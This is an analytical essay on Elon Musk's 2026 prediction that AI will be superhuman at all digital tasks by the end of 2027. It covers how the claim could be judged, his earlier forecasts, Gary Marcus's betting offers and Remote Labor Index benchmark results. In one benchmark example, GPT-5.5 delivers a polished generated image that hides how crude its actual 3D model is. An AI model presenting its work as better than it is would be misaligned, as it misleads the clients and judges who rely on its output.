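That argument only works if reporters get the words right, and most of these did not. An archive that misreports Musk as promising "nearly all" digital tasks, or the replacement of everyone in a digital job, will be of little use to anyone who wants to judge him in 2028. Reporters could also have included his record and stayed neutral, by quoting the post exactly and adding a sentence saying that in April 2024 Musk guessed AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025.

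## What the sentence claims and how it could be judged

Small changes in wording can move a forecast about AI by years. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites an older example. The experts' median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two descriptions that sound almost alike.

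### Ability, scope and deadline

Because "will be able to" concerns ability and not use, Musk could be right even about work that the law reserves for people, such as signing court papers. A model that could do a job but refuses for safety reasons would also count. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, warns that the same AI system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. A fair test would therefore average the system's results over many attempts instead of counting one lucky success.

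"Anything digital" covers every task that can be done entirely through a computer, without making or moving anything physical. That includes drafting contracts and editing films, but also adding two numbers and playing noughts and crosses. A careful person already does the last two perfectly, so AI can do them faster or more cheaply but can't get a better result. Taken literally, the prediction therefore fails on tasks such as noughts and crosses.

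The obvious fix is to count a tie as a success when the human result is already perfect. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, similarly requires a superhuman AI to outperform a representative human player in at least one game and never do worse than that player in any.

"The end of next year" means 31 December 2027. The AI has to exist by then, but the proof can come later, because a company can store a model unchanged and let testers run it in 2028.

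### Hard cases at the edge of digital work

Read literally, the exception for "shaping atoms" would not cover jobs that move things without changing their shape, such as driving a lorry. Musk had used similar words for robots, so he probably meant to exclude physical work in general.

The prediction covers steering a warehouse robot in a simulator, but not steering a real one from another city. The remote operator uses only a screen and keyboard, but the purpose of the job is to move a physical object.

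Chip design is a digital task because the designer delivers a file, which a factory uses to make the chip. *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists improvements to the circuits of production chips among AI's existing achievements. Factories take months to make a new chip, so a design from December 2027 might not be fully tested until well into 2028.

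It is harder to say whether directing a laboratory by email is a digital task. The director only reads and writes, while other people handle the samples. But if every job that can be delegated by email were digital, building a house would be digital too. It makes more sense to judge the director's instructions than the physical result. AI would then have to choose better experiments than a first-rate laboratory head with the same staff and budget. That would be difficult to show by the deadline, because experiments are slow and their results depend heavily on luck.

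Selling by video call is a digital task, since software can generate a face and a voice. It is hard to judge who sells better, because a seller who talks customers into things they don't need may bring in more money but leave the customers worse off. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* acknowledges that "superhuman" has no clear meaning in situations like this, where one side's gain is not simply the other side's loss. It proposes having experts check that the AI's strategy is not below average. Testers would also have to decide whether to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, because some would hang up.

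A novel is a file of text, so writing one is a digital task. Marcus names novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize among the things that the smartest people can do and machines still struggle with. Sales would be a poor measure, because a book can sell as a curiosity. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* recalls a 1984 book by a program called Racter that attracted interest only because a computer had written it. In a better test, judges would read AI novels that no human has edited alongside prize-winning human ones, without knowing who wrote which. Judges of fiction often disagree, so AI would have to win with many panels before the result meant much.

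Some digital work has value only because a particular person did it. Someone injured by a driver wants an apology from that driver, and a court wants a witness's own statement. AI could word either one better, but its version would still be worthless. No progress in AI can change that, so it seems fair to leave such work out of the test. Second Thoughts applies the same principle in reverse when it excludes scientific results that journals would publish only because AI produced them.

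This exemption needs a limit, or Musk's defenders could explain away any failure by saying that people just prefer human work. It shouldn't apply when graders rate the human version higher without knowing who did the work, because the difference then lies in the work itself.

### What "superhuman" could mean

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a scale that compares AI systems with skilled adults. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile on most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms every human. The scale also covers systems that do only one thing, and the version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman.

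When Musk compared AI to Stockfish at the G20 meeting, he said it would be "impossible for a human to compete in writing software with AI", according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026). His idea of superhuman therefore seems to match the top of DeepMind's scale, at least for software. He apparently claimed less for engineering and other digital fields, where IANS reports that he expected AI to become highly capable, which is well short of unbeatable.

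It is also unclear whether the AI has to beat one person or a whole team. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually all tasks. In their example, tens of thousands of experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and the AI has to do better in a tenth of the time or less. Musk's sentence doesn't require that much. But some digital tasks, such as writing a modern operating system or making an animated feature film, are too big for any one person, so the natural comparison for those is with a good team.

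People also perform better as their tools improve. In the extreme case described by Genewein and colleagues, people who may use any tool could match a superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the task. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to work under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. For Musk's claim, an expert should have ordinary software but no comparable AI model, because otherwise the expert could tie by submitting the AI's answer.

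Cotra sets a higher standard, which she calls "supremacy". An industry reaches it when its output would rise if all the people left. Chess programs have reached it, because a human partner adds nothing to them. AI could be better than every lawyer and still fall short of supremacy if a lawyer checking its drafts caught an occasional mistake.

Musk mentioned neither speed nor cost. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes AGI as working quickly, never tiring and costing less than the minimum wage. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately from ability. Quality should come first in judging the prediction, since a fast but clumsy translation would not count as superhuman. But speed is part of quality in live work, such as interpreting a conversation. Cost has little to do with ability, but a test needs some spending limit, because otherwise a company could spend a million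 dollars on computing for one contract.

### Three readings

Most of what Musk could have meant fits one of three readings:

- **Strict reading:** for every digital task, some AI system does it better than the best human.
- **Expert reading:** AI does better than top experts at virtually all digital tasks.
- **Professional reading:** AI does better than a typical paid professional at most digital tasks.

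| Reading | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who could judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A long public search finds no task at which the best person still wins | One such task | A panel that runs an open challenge and pays the best people to take part |
| Expert | AI beats top experts at 95% or more of a broad sample of tasks | Experts hold their own at more than 5% of the sample, or across a whole profession | An independent institute with specialist graders in each field |
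| Professional | AI beats typical professionals at more than half of the sample | Professionals do at least as well at half or more | Clients and employers who grade the work without knowing who did it |

The strict reading is easy to refute but almost impossible to confirm, because nobody can list every digital task. It also compares AI with the best human at each task, who is a different person from one task to the next. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* makes the same point about its own definition of full AGI, saying that no human has such intelligence and that it is more like that of many top experts combined.

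The expert reading resembles "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", a milestone used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The paper also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is a slightly different standard because an office may need a person for legal reasons even when AI does the job better. A reader who commented on an AI Futures Project forecast with similar wording objected that nobody had defined "virtually". The 95% in the table is one possible definition. It is arbitrary, but any fixed number is better than leaving the meaning open to dispute in 2028.

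OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to the professional reading. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to kinds of work, hours or wages. The AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had at least met this definition, but Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026.

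Many definitions of AGI set a lower bar than any of the three readings. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only that AI match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, who may know nothing about accounting or film editing. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the term commonly means a system that would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Musk's prediction requires AI to exceed people, so a company announcing AGI in 2027 would not by itself make the prediction true.

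### Why "anything" is so demanding

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that digital work consists of 100 kinds of task and AI has a 97% chance of beating the best human at each kind by the deadline. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of succeeding at all of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The prediction, read strictly, would probably be false even though AI would succeed at 97 of the 100 on average. For an even chance of succeeding at all 100, AI would need about a 99.3% chance at each.

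The outcomes are not independent, because the same few models do many kinds of work. A training method that makes a model better at noticing its own mistakes will probably help it with both contracts and accounts. The simplest way to include this dependence is to sort the 100 kinds of work into equal groups, where the kinds within a group succeed or fail together and the groups are independent of each other.

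| Number of groups | Calculation | Chance of success at all 100 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97¹⁰⁰ | 5% |
| 20 | 0.97²⁰ | 54% |
| 10 | 0.97¹⁰ | 74% |
| 1 | 0.97 | 97% |

It is more realistic to assume that success at every kind of task depends partly on the general pace of progress. Say there is an 80% chance of fast progress, in which case AI has a 99.5% chance at each kind of task, and a 20% chance of slow progress, in which case it has an 87% chance at each. The average is still 97%, since 0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.87 = 0.97. But the chance of success at all 100 is now 0.8 × 0.995¹⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.87¹⁰⁰, or about 48%, nearly all of which comes from the case of fast progress.

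Allowing a few exceptions makes an even bigger difference. With independent outcomes, AI has a 92% chance of succeeding at 95 or more of the 100 kinds, compared with 5% for all of them. Correlation lowers the chance of reaching 95, to about 80% in the example with fast and slow progress, because slow progress would hold back many kinds of work at once. If AI abilities rise and fall together, the strict reading is therefore more likely to come true than it would be with independent outcomes, and a reading with exceptions is slightly less likely.

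Researchers don't yet know how closely these abilities go together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence in machines largely without using the research on g. Genewein and colleagues think AI may well remain "jagged", far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Such an AI would be unlikely to succeed at every task, even if its average performance were very high.

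Average scores hide this kind of unevenness. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes rating an AI agent in each area, such as reasoning or memory, by its worst result across several sets of tests. An agent that excels on nine sets and fails the tenth would be rated on the tenth. The strict reading applies the same standard to digital work as a whole.

### Rules for a verdict

Forecasting platforms deal with vague claims by writing resolution criteria before anyone makes a forecast. The criteria state what counts as a yes, by what date, who or what decides, and what happens if the outcome is unclear. For example, the platform Metaculus has a long-running question about the first general AI system, which requires a single system to pass four tests. One is an exam covering dozens of subjects, in which the system must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. These criteria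 would not suit Musk's prediction, because another test is to assemble a model car and his prediction covers only digital tasks.

Rules for judging the prediction would have to start with a fixed list of tasks, such as a sample of the jobs on offer on a freelance website in August 2026, when Musk wrote. Second Thoughts explains why using the jobs on offer in December 2027 would mislead. Customers stop posting a job once AI can do it cheaply, so the jobs that remain are the ones AI still can't do, and its success rate could stay near zero however good it became. Burnell and colleagues add that testers should keep the tasks secret, so that no model can learn the answers in training, and that an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.

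The rules also have to say how big a lead counts. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) suggests a formula. Testers divide the tasks into families and give them to the AI and to groups of experts under identical constraints, including a limit on spending. For each family they calculate a margin:

margin = (AI's average score − experts' average score) ÷ standard error of the difference

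The standard error measures how much the average difference between AI and the experts typically varies by chance. AI wins a family of tasks if its margin, the average difference divided by the standard error, is at least 2. Suppose AI averages 82 points and the experts 78, and the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 20 ÷ √100 = 2, so the margin is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and AI wins. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 4 and the margin is only 1, so the same lead is not enough. AI's coverage is the share of families it wins, and the strict reading requires 100% coverage.

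On that reading, though, AI has to beat the best human rather than an average of experts, and Burnell and colleagues warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Leaving one person out of a sample of a thousand changes the average little, but it may change the top score a lot if that person is the best.

Musk wrote "AI" and not "an AI", so different systems could do different tasks. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes a world in which many specialised AI services together provide superhuman abilities, with no need for a single all-purpose agent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that no system with finite resources could match or exceed people directly over such a wide range. If that is right, the prediction would fail under a rule that required one system, but a collection of specialists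 could still fulfil it. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because a company could use a simple program to pass each request to the right specialist model, and Burnell and colleagues would test the whole bundle as one system.

An unreleased model should also count, because the prediction is about what AI can do, not what the public can buy. But a company's word is not enough when it profits from a good result, so a reasonable rule would accept an unreleased model only if outside testers had examined it. Metaculus similarly asks when the first such system will be devised, tested and publicly announced.

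### How literally to take a casual post

People use "anything" loosely, as when someone who says they will "eat anything" means any ordinary food. Musk replied in haste, and a literal reading would make his sentence false because AI can't beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, which he can't have had in mind. He was also more cautious the next day about fields other than software, which suggests that he did not mean AI would beat the best person at every task.

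The thread gives good reason to take Musk's "anything" literally. He was answering Rauch's remark about the exceptions people keep finding, so the word should rule out such exceptions. He also named one exception, physical work, and a speaker who names one usually implies that there are no others of any importance.

Loose readings also make it too easy for a forecaster to be right. Aguilera Briones proposes that anyone who judges claims about AGI should ask who wrote the definition, who profits from it and who may change it later. A definition from an interested party is less suitable as a public standard, though it is not automatically wrong. Musk sells AI, so he should not decide in 2028 what he meant in 2026. A bet with Marcus would have forced Musk to agree on terms. Marcus says he offered him a million-dollar bet on this prediction, as he had on the one from 2024, and got no reply either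 time.

The expert reading is the fairest of the three because it keeps the usual meaning of "superhuman" and allows "anything" a few exceptions, as ordinary speech does. The professional reading is too generous to Musk. AI that did most digital jobs better than the typical person in them would transform office work, but it could still be far worse than the best accountants, for example, so it wouldn't be superhuman in the usual sense.

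## Musk's other dates for AI and how they turned out

Musk has been giving dates for human-level or superhuman AI since at least 2017. By early December 2026 two of those dates had passed, and both predictions were wrong. Since April 2024 he has nearly always expected AI to overtake people within about two years, so readers can learn very little from the date in his latest prediction. He allowed more time in his older forecasts, and those may still come true.

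### Forecasts from 2017 to September 2026

In 2017 Musk responded to a study that predicted AI would outperform people at everything by 2060. Mehta recalls that Musk thought it would happen much sooner. In spring 2022 Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus disputed that within days in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

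Musk became much bolder in April 2024, in a live audio discussion on X that Fortune covered on 9 April in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024). In late October he spoke by video link to an investment conference in Riyadh, and New Atlas published the main quotes the next day. Two summaries cover his talks in 2025, a June summary by Founderboat (2025) and one by the investment site Longport. Mehta also mentions a forecast Musk made in Davos in January 2026. In July he gave The Economist a long interview, which Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) summarises.

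| Date of forecast | What AI would do | Deadline | How sure he sounded | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperform people at everything | About 2030 to 2040 | Expected it | Not due |
| Spring 2022 | Reach AGI | 2029 | Most likely | Not due |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | "My guess", "probably" | Missed |
| April 2024 | Exceed all humans in total computing power | 2029 | "Probably" | Not due |
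| October 2024 | Do anything that any human can do | October 2026 at the latest | "Possibly" | Missed |
| June 2025 | Reach digital superintelligence | As soon as 2025 or 2026 | "Could" | Not in 2025; 2026 not over |
| 2025 | Be smarter than any individual human | 2026 | May | Due on 31 December |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | As early as the end of 2026 | Could | Earliest date is 31 December |
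| July 2026 | Exceed the sum of human intelligence | 2031 | No hedge reported | Not due |
| 31 August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | "Will" | Not due |
| 1 September 2026 | Write software so well that people can't compete | Some time in 2027 | "My prediction" | Not due |
| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | "Will", with a "maybe" for 2028 | Not due |

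Musk's later predictions confirm that both earlier ones missed. In January 2026 he was still predicting AI smarter than any human, so by his own account it had not arrived in 2025. On 31 August 2026 he gave AI another sixteen months to become superhuman at digital tasks alone, so he can't have expected it to do everything people can do by October.

Musk's forecasts for 2026 will be harder to judge because he said only that these things could or may happen, and because "smarter" has no agreed measure.

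Mehta writes that Musk's dates keep getting closer, and Marcus writes that he keeps pushing them back. Each is right about a different period. Between 2017 and 2024, Musk moved his date up from the 2030s to 2025, and since then he has pushed it back to 2026 and then 2027. His older forecasts now look better than his newer ones. In 2022, his forecast of AGI by 2029 seemed rash enough that a group of experts offered to bet against it, but it is no longer unusual among specialists' forecasts. Musk saw earlier than most people that progress would be fast, but he has been poor at predicting the year.

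### What he said after the prediction

As far as the conflicting reports show, Musk didn't change the date or scope of his prediction when he spoke to the G20 ministers in Chapel Hill the next day. He still gave the end of 2027 for digital work and, according to IANS, expected AI to be unbeatable at programming "at some point next year", which his post had already implied.

Musk did describe an obstacle, saying that analysts expected power for AI chips to fall at least 15 gigawatts short in 2027, the year his prediction is supposed to come true. A shortage mainly limits how many copies of a model can run, rather than how good the best model is, but it could also delay the training of new models.

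Three weeks later, Musk changed both the date and the scope. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had reposted a forecast from May 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Jin reports that his examples included physics, medicine and archaeology. Musk called this conservative and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest".

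Chollet and Musk made different forecasts. Chollet meant that scientists would come to depend on computing, much as shops and delivery companies already depend on software, and people could still be doing the science. Musk meant that AI would outdo the scientists. Taken literally, his forecast also covered physical work, because archaeologists dig and chemists handle samples. He may have meant only the intellectual side of each science, which would make the claim similar to his August one.

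Musk had given himself up to twelve more months than he had on 31 August, although Mehta wrote that he had "once again brought forward" his timeline. The extension doesn't change the deadline for the August prediction, but it may mean that he was less sure of 2027 than he had sounded.

At a White House event with President Trump on 29 September, Musk predicted an "age of abundance", in which robots and superintelligence would give everyone better medical care than Musk himself gets. *Elon Musk* (Hilotin, 2026) gives no date for when this would happen. Musk also argued that jobs would change as they always have, and suggested that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition. Strong demand is compatible with superhuman AI at every digital task by the end of 2027 only if employers are slow to adopt it, or if the demand is for physical work.

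IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Desk Jobs 'Like Lightning' in Resurfaced Clip* (October 2026) repeats remarks from Musk's 2025 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, so it isn't a newer forecast.

### Whether he only changed the date

Marcus compares the prediction with Musk's guess of April 2024 and concludes that "all he did was quietly push back the date". Musk did move the deadline by 24 months, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, but about 29 months passed between the two statements. The deadline was about 21 months away in 2024 and 16 months away in 2026, so by his own estimates the goal has come closer, but slowly. If the remaining time kept shrinking by five months every 29 months, it would reach zero in 2034. Two statements are far too few for a real projection, but the calculation shows that a deadline can keep slipping and still be met eventually.

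On the strict or the expert reading, the new prediction also requires more than the earlier one, because AI must beat specialists at their own work. An AI could be smarter than any one human and still be worse than a tax lawyer at tax law and a film editor at editing, just as a brilliant person is. Marcus's charge is too mild, because Musk made the claim harder to meet and dropped his earlier hedges as well as setting a later date.

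Musk's October 2024 remark in Riyadh would have suited Marcus's purpose better. He predicted then that AI would be able to do "anything that any human can do" by October 2026 at the latest, which is close to his new claim about "anything digital". He made the new prediction 22 months after the Riyadh remark, and its deadline is 14 months later than the old one. The new prediction leaves out physical work but raises the level from human to superhuman.

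Musk has most clearly repeated a different forecast, that AI will surpass all humans combined. In April 2024 he thought AI's total computing power would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. In 2025 he expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined by 2030, and in July 2026 he told The Economist that AI would overtake the sum of human intelligence in five years. The wording varies and "five years" may just be a round number, but the deadline has moved about a year later each year. None of these deadlines has passed, so he hasn't been wrong yet. But because the date stays about five years away, readers can't tell from it whether progress is faster or slower than he expected.

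His dates also seem to depend very little on the evidence he gives for them. The reason he gave in 2024 was that hardware was growing tenfold every nine months, or more than twentyfold a year. At the G20 meeting he put the growth of AI chip production at 40 to 50% a year. These figures measure different things, because newer chips are also faster. But even if chips doubled in speed every year, producing 50% more of them would only triple the computing power added each year. If hardware growth had determined his dates, they should have slipped much further.

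Other evidence he has offered is weaker still. In Riyadh he said AI was getting "10 times better per year" without saying what he was measuring. In early August 2026, four weeks before the prediction, he posted a bar chart with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". Its vertical axis had no label or scale. In *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, Novak (2026) traced the chart to a nearly identical one by the investor Paul Graham, who had suggested that his showed one company's revenue.

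### Financial interest and inside knowledge

Cursor is one of several Musk businesses that become more valuable when investors expect AI to advance quickly. SpaceX's merger with xAI in February 2026 was a $250 billion deal, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s Merger, Palantir’s Impressive Revenue Growth, New Disney CEO* (2026). InternetUA reports that SpaceX also rents computing power to Google and Anthropic, so it earns money even when their models are better than Grok. Musk expects AI to run mostly in space by the start of the next decade, according to Ma (2026), which would require many of the rocket launches that SpaceX sells. Marcus complains that Musk's errors always go in the direction that raises his share price.

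The same businesses let him see things outsiders can't, including xAI's unreleased models, how programmers use Cursor, and how much computing power two of his rivals rent from him. He probably can't see those rivals' best unreleased models, which matter more for his prediction because xAI is behind. Inside knowledge didn't help him much before. He was already running xAI in April 2024, when he made his incorrect prediction for the end of 2025, but he made his forecast for 2029 before he founded the company.

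Money doesn't explain everything Musk says about AI. He told The Economist that he doubted humans would still be in control in ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI*, a summary by the forum user SmokingJoe (2026), and he has put the risk of a catastrophe at 10 to 20%. Such warnings would be a strange way to advertise most products, although they do make AI sound extremely powerful. His financial interests may make it easier for him to believe his own forecasts. Whether he is mainly optimistic or mainly selling matters little for judging the prediction, because in either case he would have posted it even if it was going to be wrong.

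### Marcus's offers to bet

Marcus has been trying to get Musk to bet on his dates since 2022. His first offer was a bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029. In an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he called Musk's record on timelines "spotty". Other experts joined in and raised the stake to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, offered to host the bet on his website, according to The Next Web (2022). Musk didn't respond.

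The day after Musk's guess of April 2024, Marcus offered him a $1 million bet in another open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Damion Hankejh raised the offer to the $10 million in the title. Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that the Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply, and that in Musk's place he wouldn't take it either. Mind Matters quotes Marcus as saying, after Musk's Riyadh remark in October, that his million-dollar offer still stood. He offered a million dollars again on the prediction of August 2026, and again there was no reply.

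Musk would have lost the bet on the end of 2025. The 2029 bet is still undecided, and a win for Marcus looks much less certain than it did in 2022.

We can't infer much from Musk's silence, since a million dollars is almost nothing to the richest person in the world and losing to a well-known critic would be embarrassing. He does like to talk about betting, though. According to 环球市场播报, he told the G20 ministers that he would stake real money on there being a billion humanoid robots within ten years. But he didn't respond when Marcus offered him a bet for a specific sum.

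### How far the prediction should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is that Musk made the prediction. The size of the revision depends on how likely he was to make the prediction if it is true, compared with if it is false.

As an illustration, suppose a reader gave the prediction a 20% chance before hearing of Musk's post. Suppose also that there was a 90% chance Musk would post it if it is going to come true, and an 80% chance if it isn't.

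- True, and Musk posts it: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
- False, and Musk posts it anyway: 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64
- Chance that it is true, given the post: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.64) = 0.22

The reader's estimate should rise from 20% to about 22%. A more selective forecaster might make the same prediction 60% of the time if it were true and only 10% of the time if it were false. That forecaster's prediction would raise the estimate from 20% to 60%.

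The 80% is the most important number, and Musk's record makes a high figure reasonable. He twice predicted that AI would soon match or surpass people, and both dates passed without it happening. His forecasts about driverless cars were also too early. Wadhwa and Marcus noted in June 2022 that the self-driving taxis he had promised "still aren't here". In August 2026, Tesla was still preparing to launch the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, according to a headline in The Information.

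Musk's missed dates for self-driving cars are a reason to expect his AI date to be too early as well, but they can't be used to estimate by how much. A car that handles nearly every street can still be years from finished because of the rare situations that remain, and some difficult digital tasks may similarly remain for AI. But a driverless taxi can kill people and needs factories and permits, while a company can release a new model for office work as soon as it is ready.

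Musk's post, his G20 talk and his reply to Chollet all express one opinion within about three weeks, so together they provide little more evidence than the first one alone. A reader who wrongly treated ten such statements as independent would multiply the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, ten times and end up with a probability of about 45%.

Musk's record on earlier dates doesn't make this prediction less likely to come true than it was before he made it. His support for an idea would be a reason to reject it only if he were more likely to predict things that turn out false than things that turn out true.

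Because Musk is habitually optimistic about AI, a lack of optimism from him is more informative than another optimistic date. If he had passed up the chance to give such a date, the reader's estimate would have fallen from 20% to 11% under the same illustrative numbers, a much bigger change than his post justifies. His small retreat to "maybe 2028" in September may therefore deserve more attention than his confident August post.

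## Controlled tests of AI against skilled people

Musk's dates are poor evidence about AI, so tests in which AI and skilled people do the same work matter more. The results vary widely. In 2026 AI did far better than generalist physicians at diagnosing difficult cases and solved nearly every problem in a set of physics calculations, but it failed every task that one research group took from its own staff's work. On real freelance projects, AI matched the professionals 2.5% of the time in October 2025 and 41.3% of the time in November 2026.

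### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The freelance projects come from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built it from 240 projects professionals had already completed. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

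For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped the categories that would be hard to test, recruited 358 freelancers to supply past work, and collected 550 projects. After several rounds of checks, they kept 240 projects from 23 categories. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but a few very large jobs raise those averages. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

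An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The score, which Mazeika and colleagues call the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's.

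AI can't yet replace the people who judge these projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The paper gives the example of a project that asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The picture should have shown GPT-5.5's 3D model, which was crude and had no surface textures, but a judge had to open the model's file to find that out. An AI judge that the Center tried accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%.

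The human judges may also be less reliable than their agreement rate suggests. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, and two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The judges also spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each project. Their reliability matters much more now that AI passes about 40% of the time and many of the decisions are close.

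### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| AI system | Automation rate | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The last three scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model it released on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in a high score, and its table doesn't name the judges. But the model ran at "high effort", and the same table lists an "xhigh" setting for one coding test, so 41.3% may not be the best it can do.

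The agents' early failures were often obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By the time Fable 5 reached 15.8%, the work looked far better at first glance, but a jeweller would still have rejected its ring because the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% comes from better testing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center later allowed 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it improves. The extra time and software weren't enough by themselves, since Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% with both. But the two scores don't measure quite the same thing, and any gain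 from raising the limit from one hour to 24 can't be repeated.

### Extending the trend to the end of 2027

A straight line through the two scores would reach 84% by Musk's deadline and pass 100% a few months later, which is impossible. Forecasters therefore often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. When log-odds rise steadily, the percentage follows an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

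- October 2025: 2.5 ÷ 97.5 = 0.0256, with a logarithm of −3.66
- November 2026: 41.3 ÷ 58.7 = 0.704, with a logarithm of −0.35
- Rise: 3.31 in about 12.5 months, or 0.265 a month
- Further rise by 31 December 2027: 0.265 × 13.7 = 3.63
- Projected log-odds: −0.35 + 3.63 = 3.28, or odds of about 27 to 1

Odds of 27 to 1 correspond to a score of about 96%. A curve of this kind fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape.

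The forecast also depends heavily on one model. If Anthropic had not released Fable 5.2, the best score in its November table would have been Opus 5.5's 21.3%, and the same method would have forecast 78% for the end of 2027. Chance in the starting score matters little by comparison. Manus passed on only six projects, but the forecast would still be 94% if it had passed on nine.

The scores in between offer some support for the curve. Fable 5 reached 15.8% within eight months of the benchmark's release, close to the curve's prediction. Progress then slowed before Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the record. That could be a lasting acceleration or a single jump, and scores from the next few models will show which.

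The Center found that AI's success rate on the index does not fall as projects take people longer, unlike in programming, where AI has managed short jobs before longer ones. AI can finish some work, such as digital art, in minutes when a person would need hours, but it struggles to transcribe music or try out a game that runs in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly. If the remaining projects require hearing or fast visual reactions that models lack, the score could level off well below 96%.

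### Matching a freelancer is not being superhuman

Even a score of 96% would be weak evidence that AI is superhuman. Each project compares it with one freelancer. The freelancers were experienced, with an average of 89 previous jobs on Upwork, but the average price and working time work out to about $22 an hour, and the best animators and architects in the world don't usually work at that rate.

The automation rate also counts a tie as a success, while all three readings of Musk's prediction require AI to do better than people. The judges record whether the AI's version is better overall than the professional's, but the rate adds those wins to the ties. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have, which could show AI outperforming the professionals. They set the professionals' score at 1,000, and Manus reached about 510. An AI at 1,400 would be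 favoured ten to one over the professionals. Such a score would be real evidence of superhuman freelance work, though the comparison covers only these freelancers.

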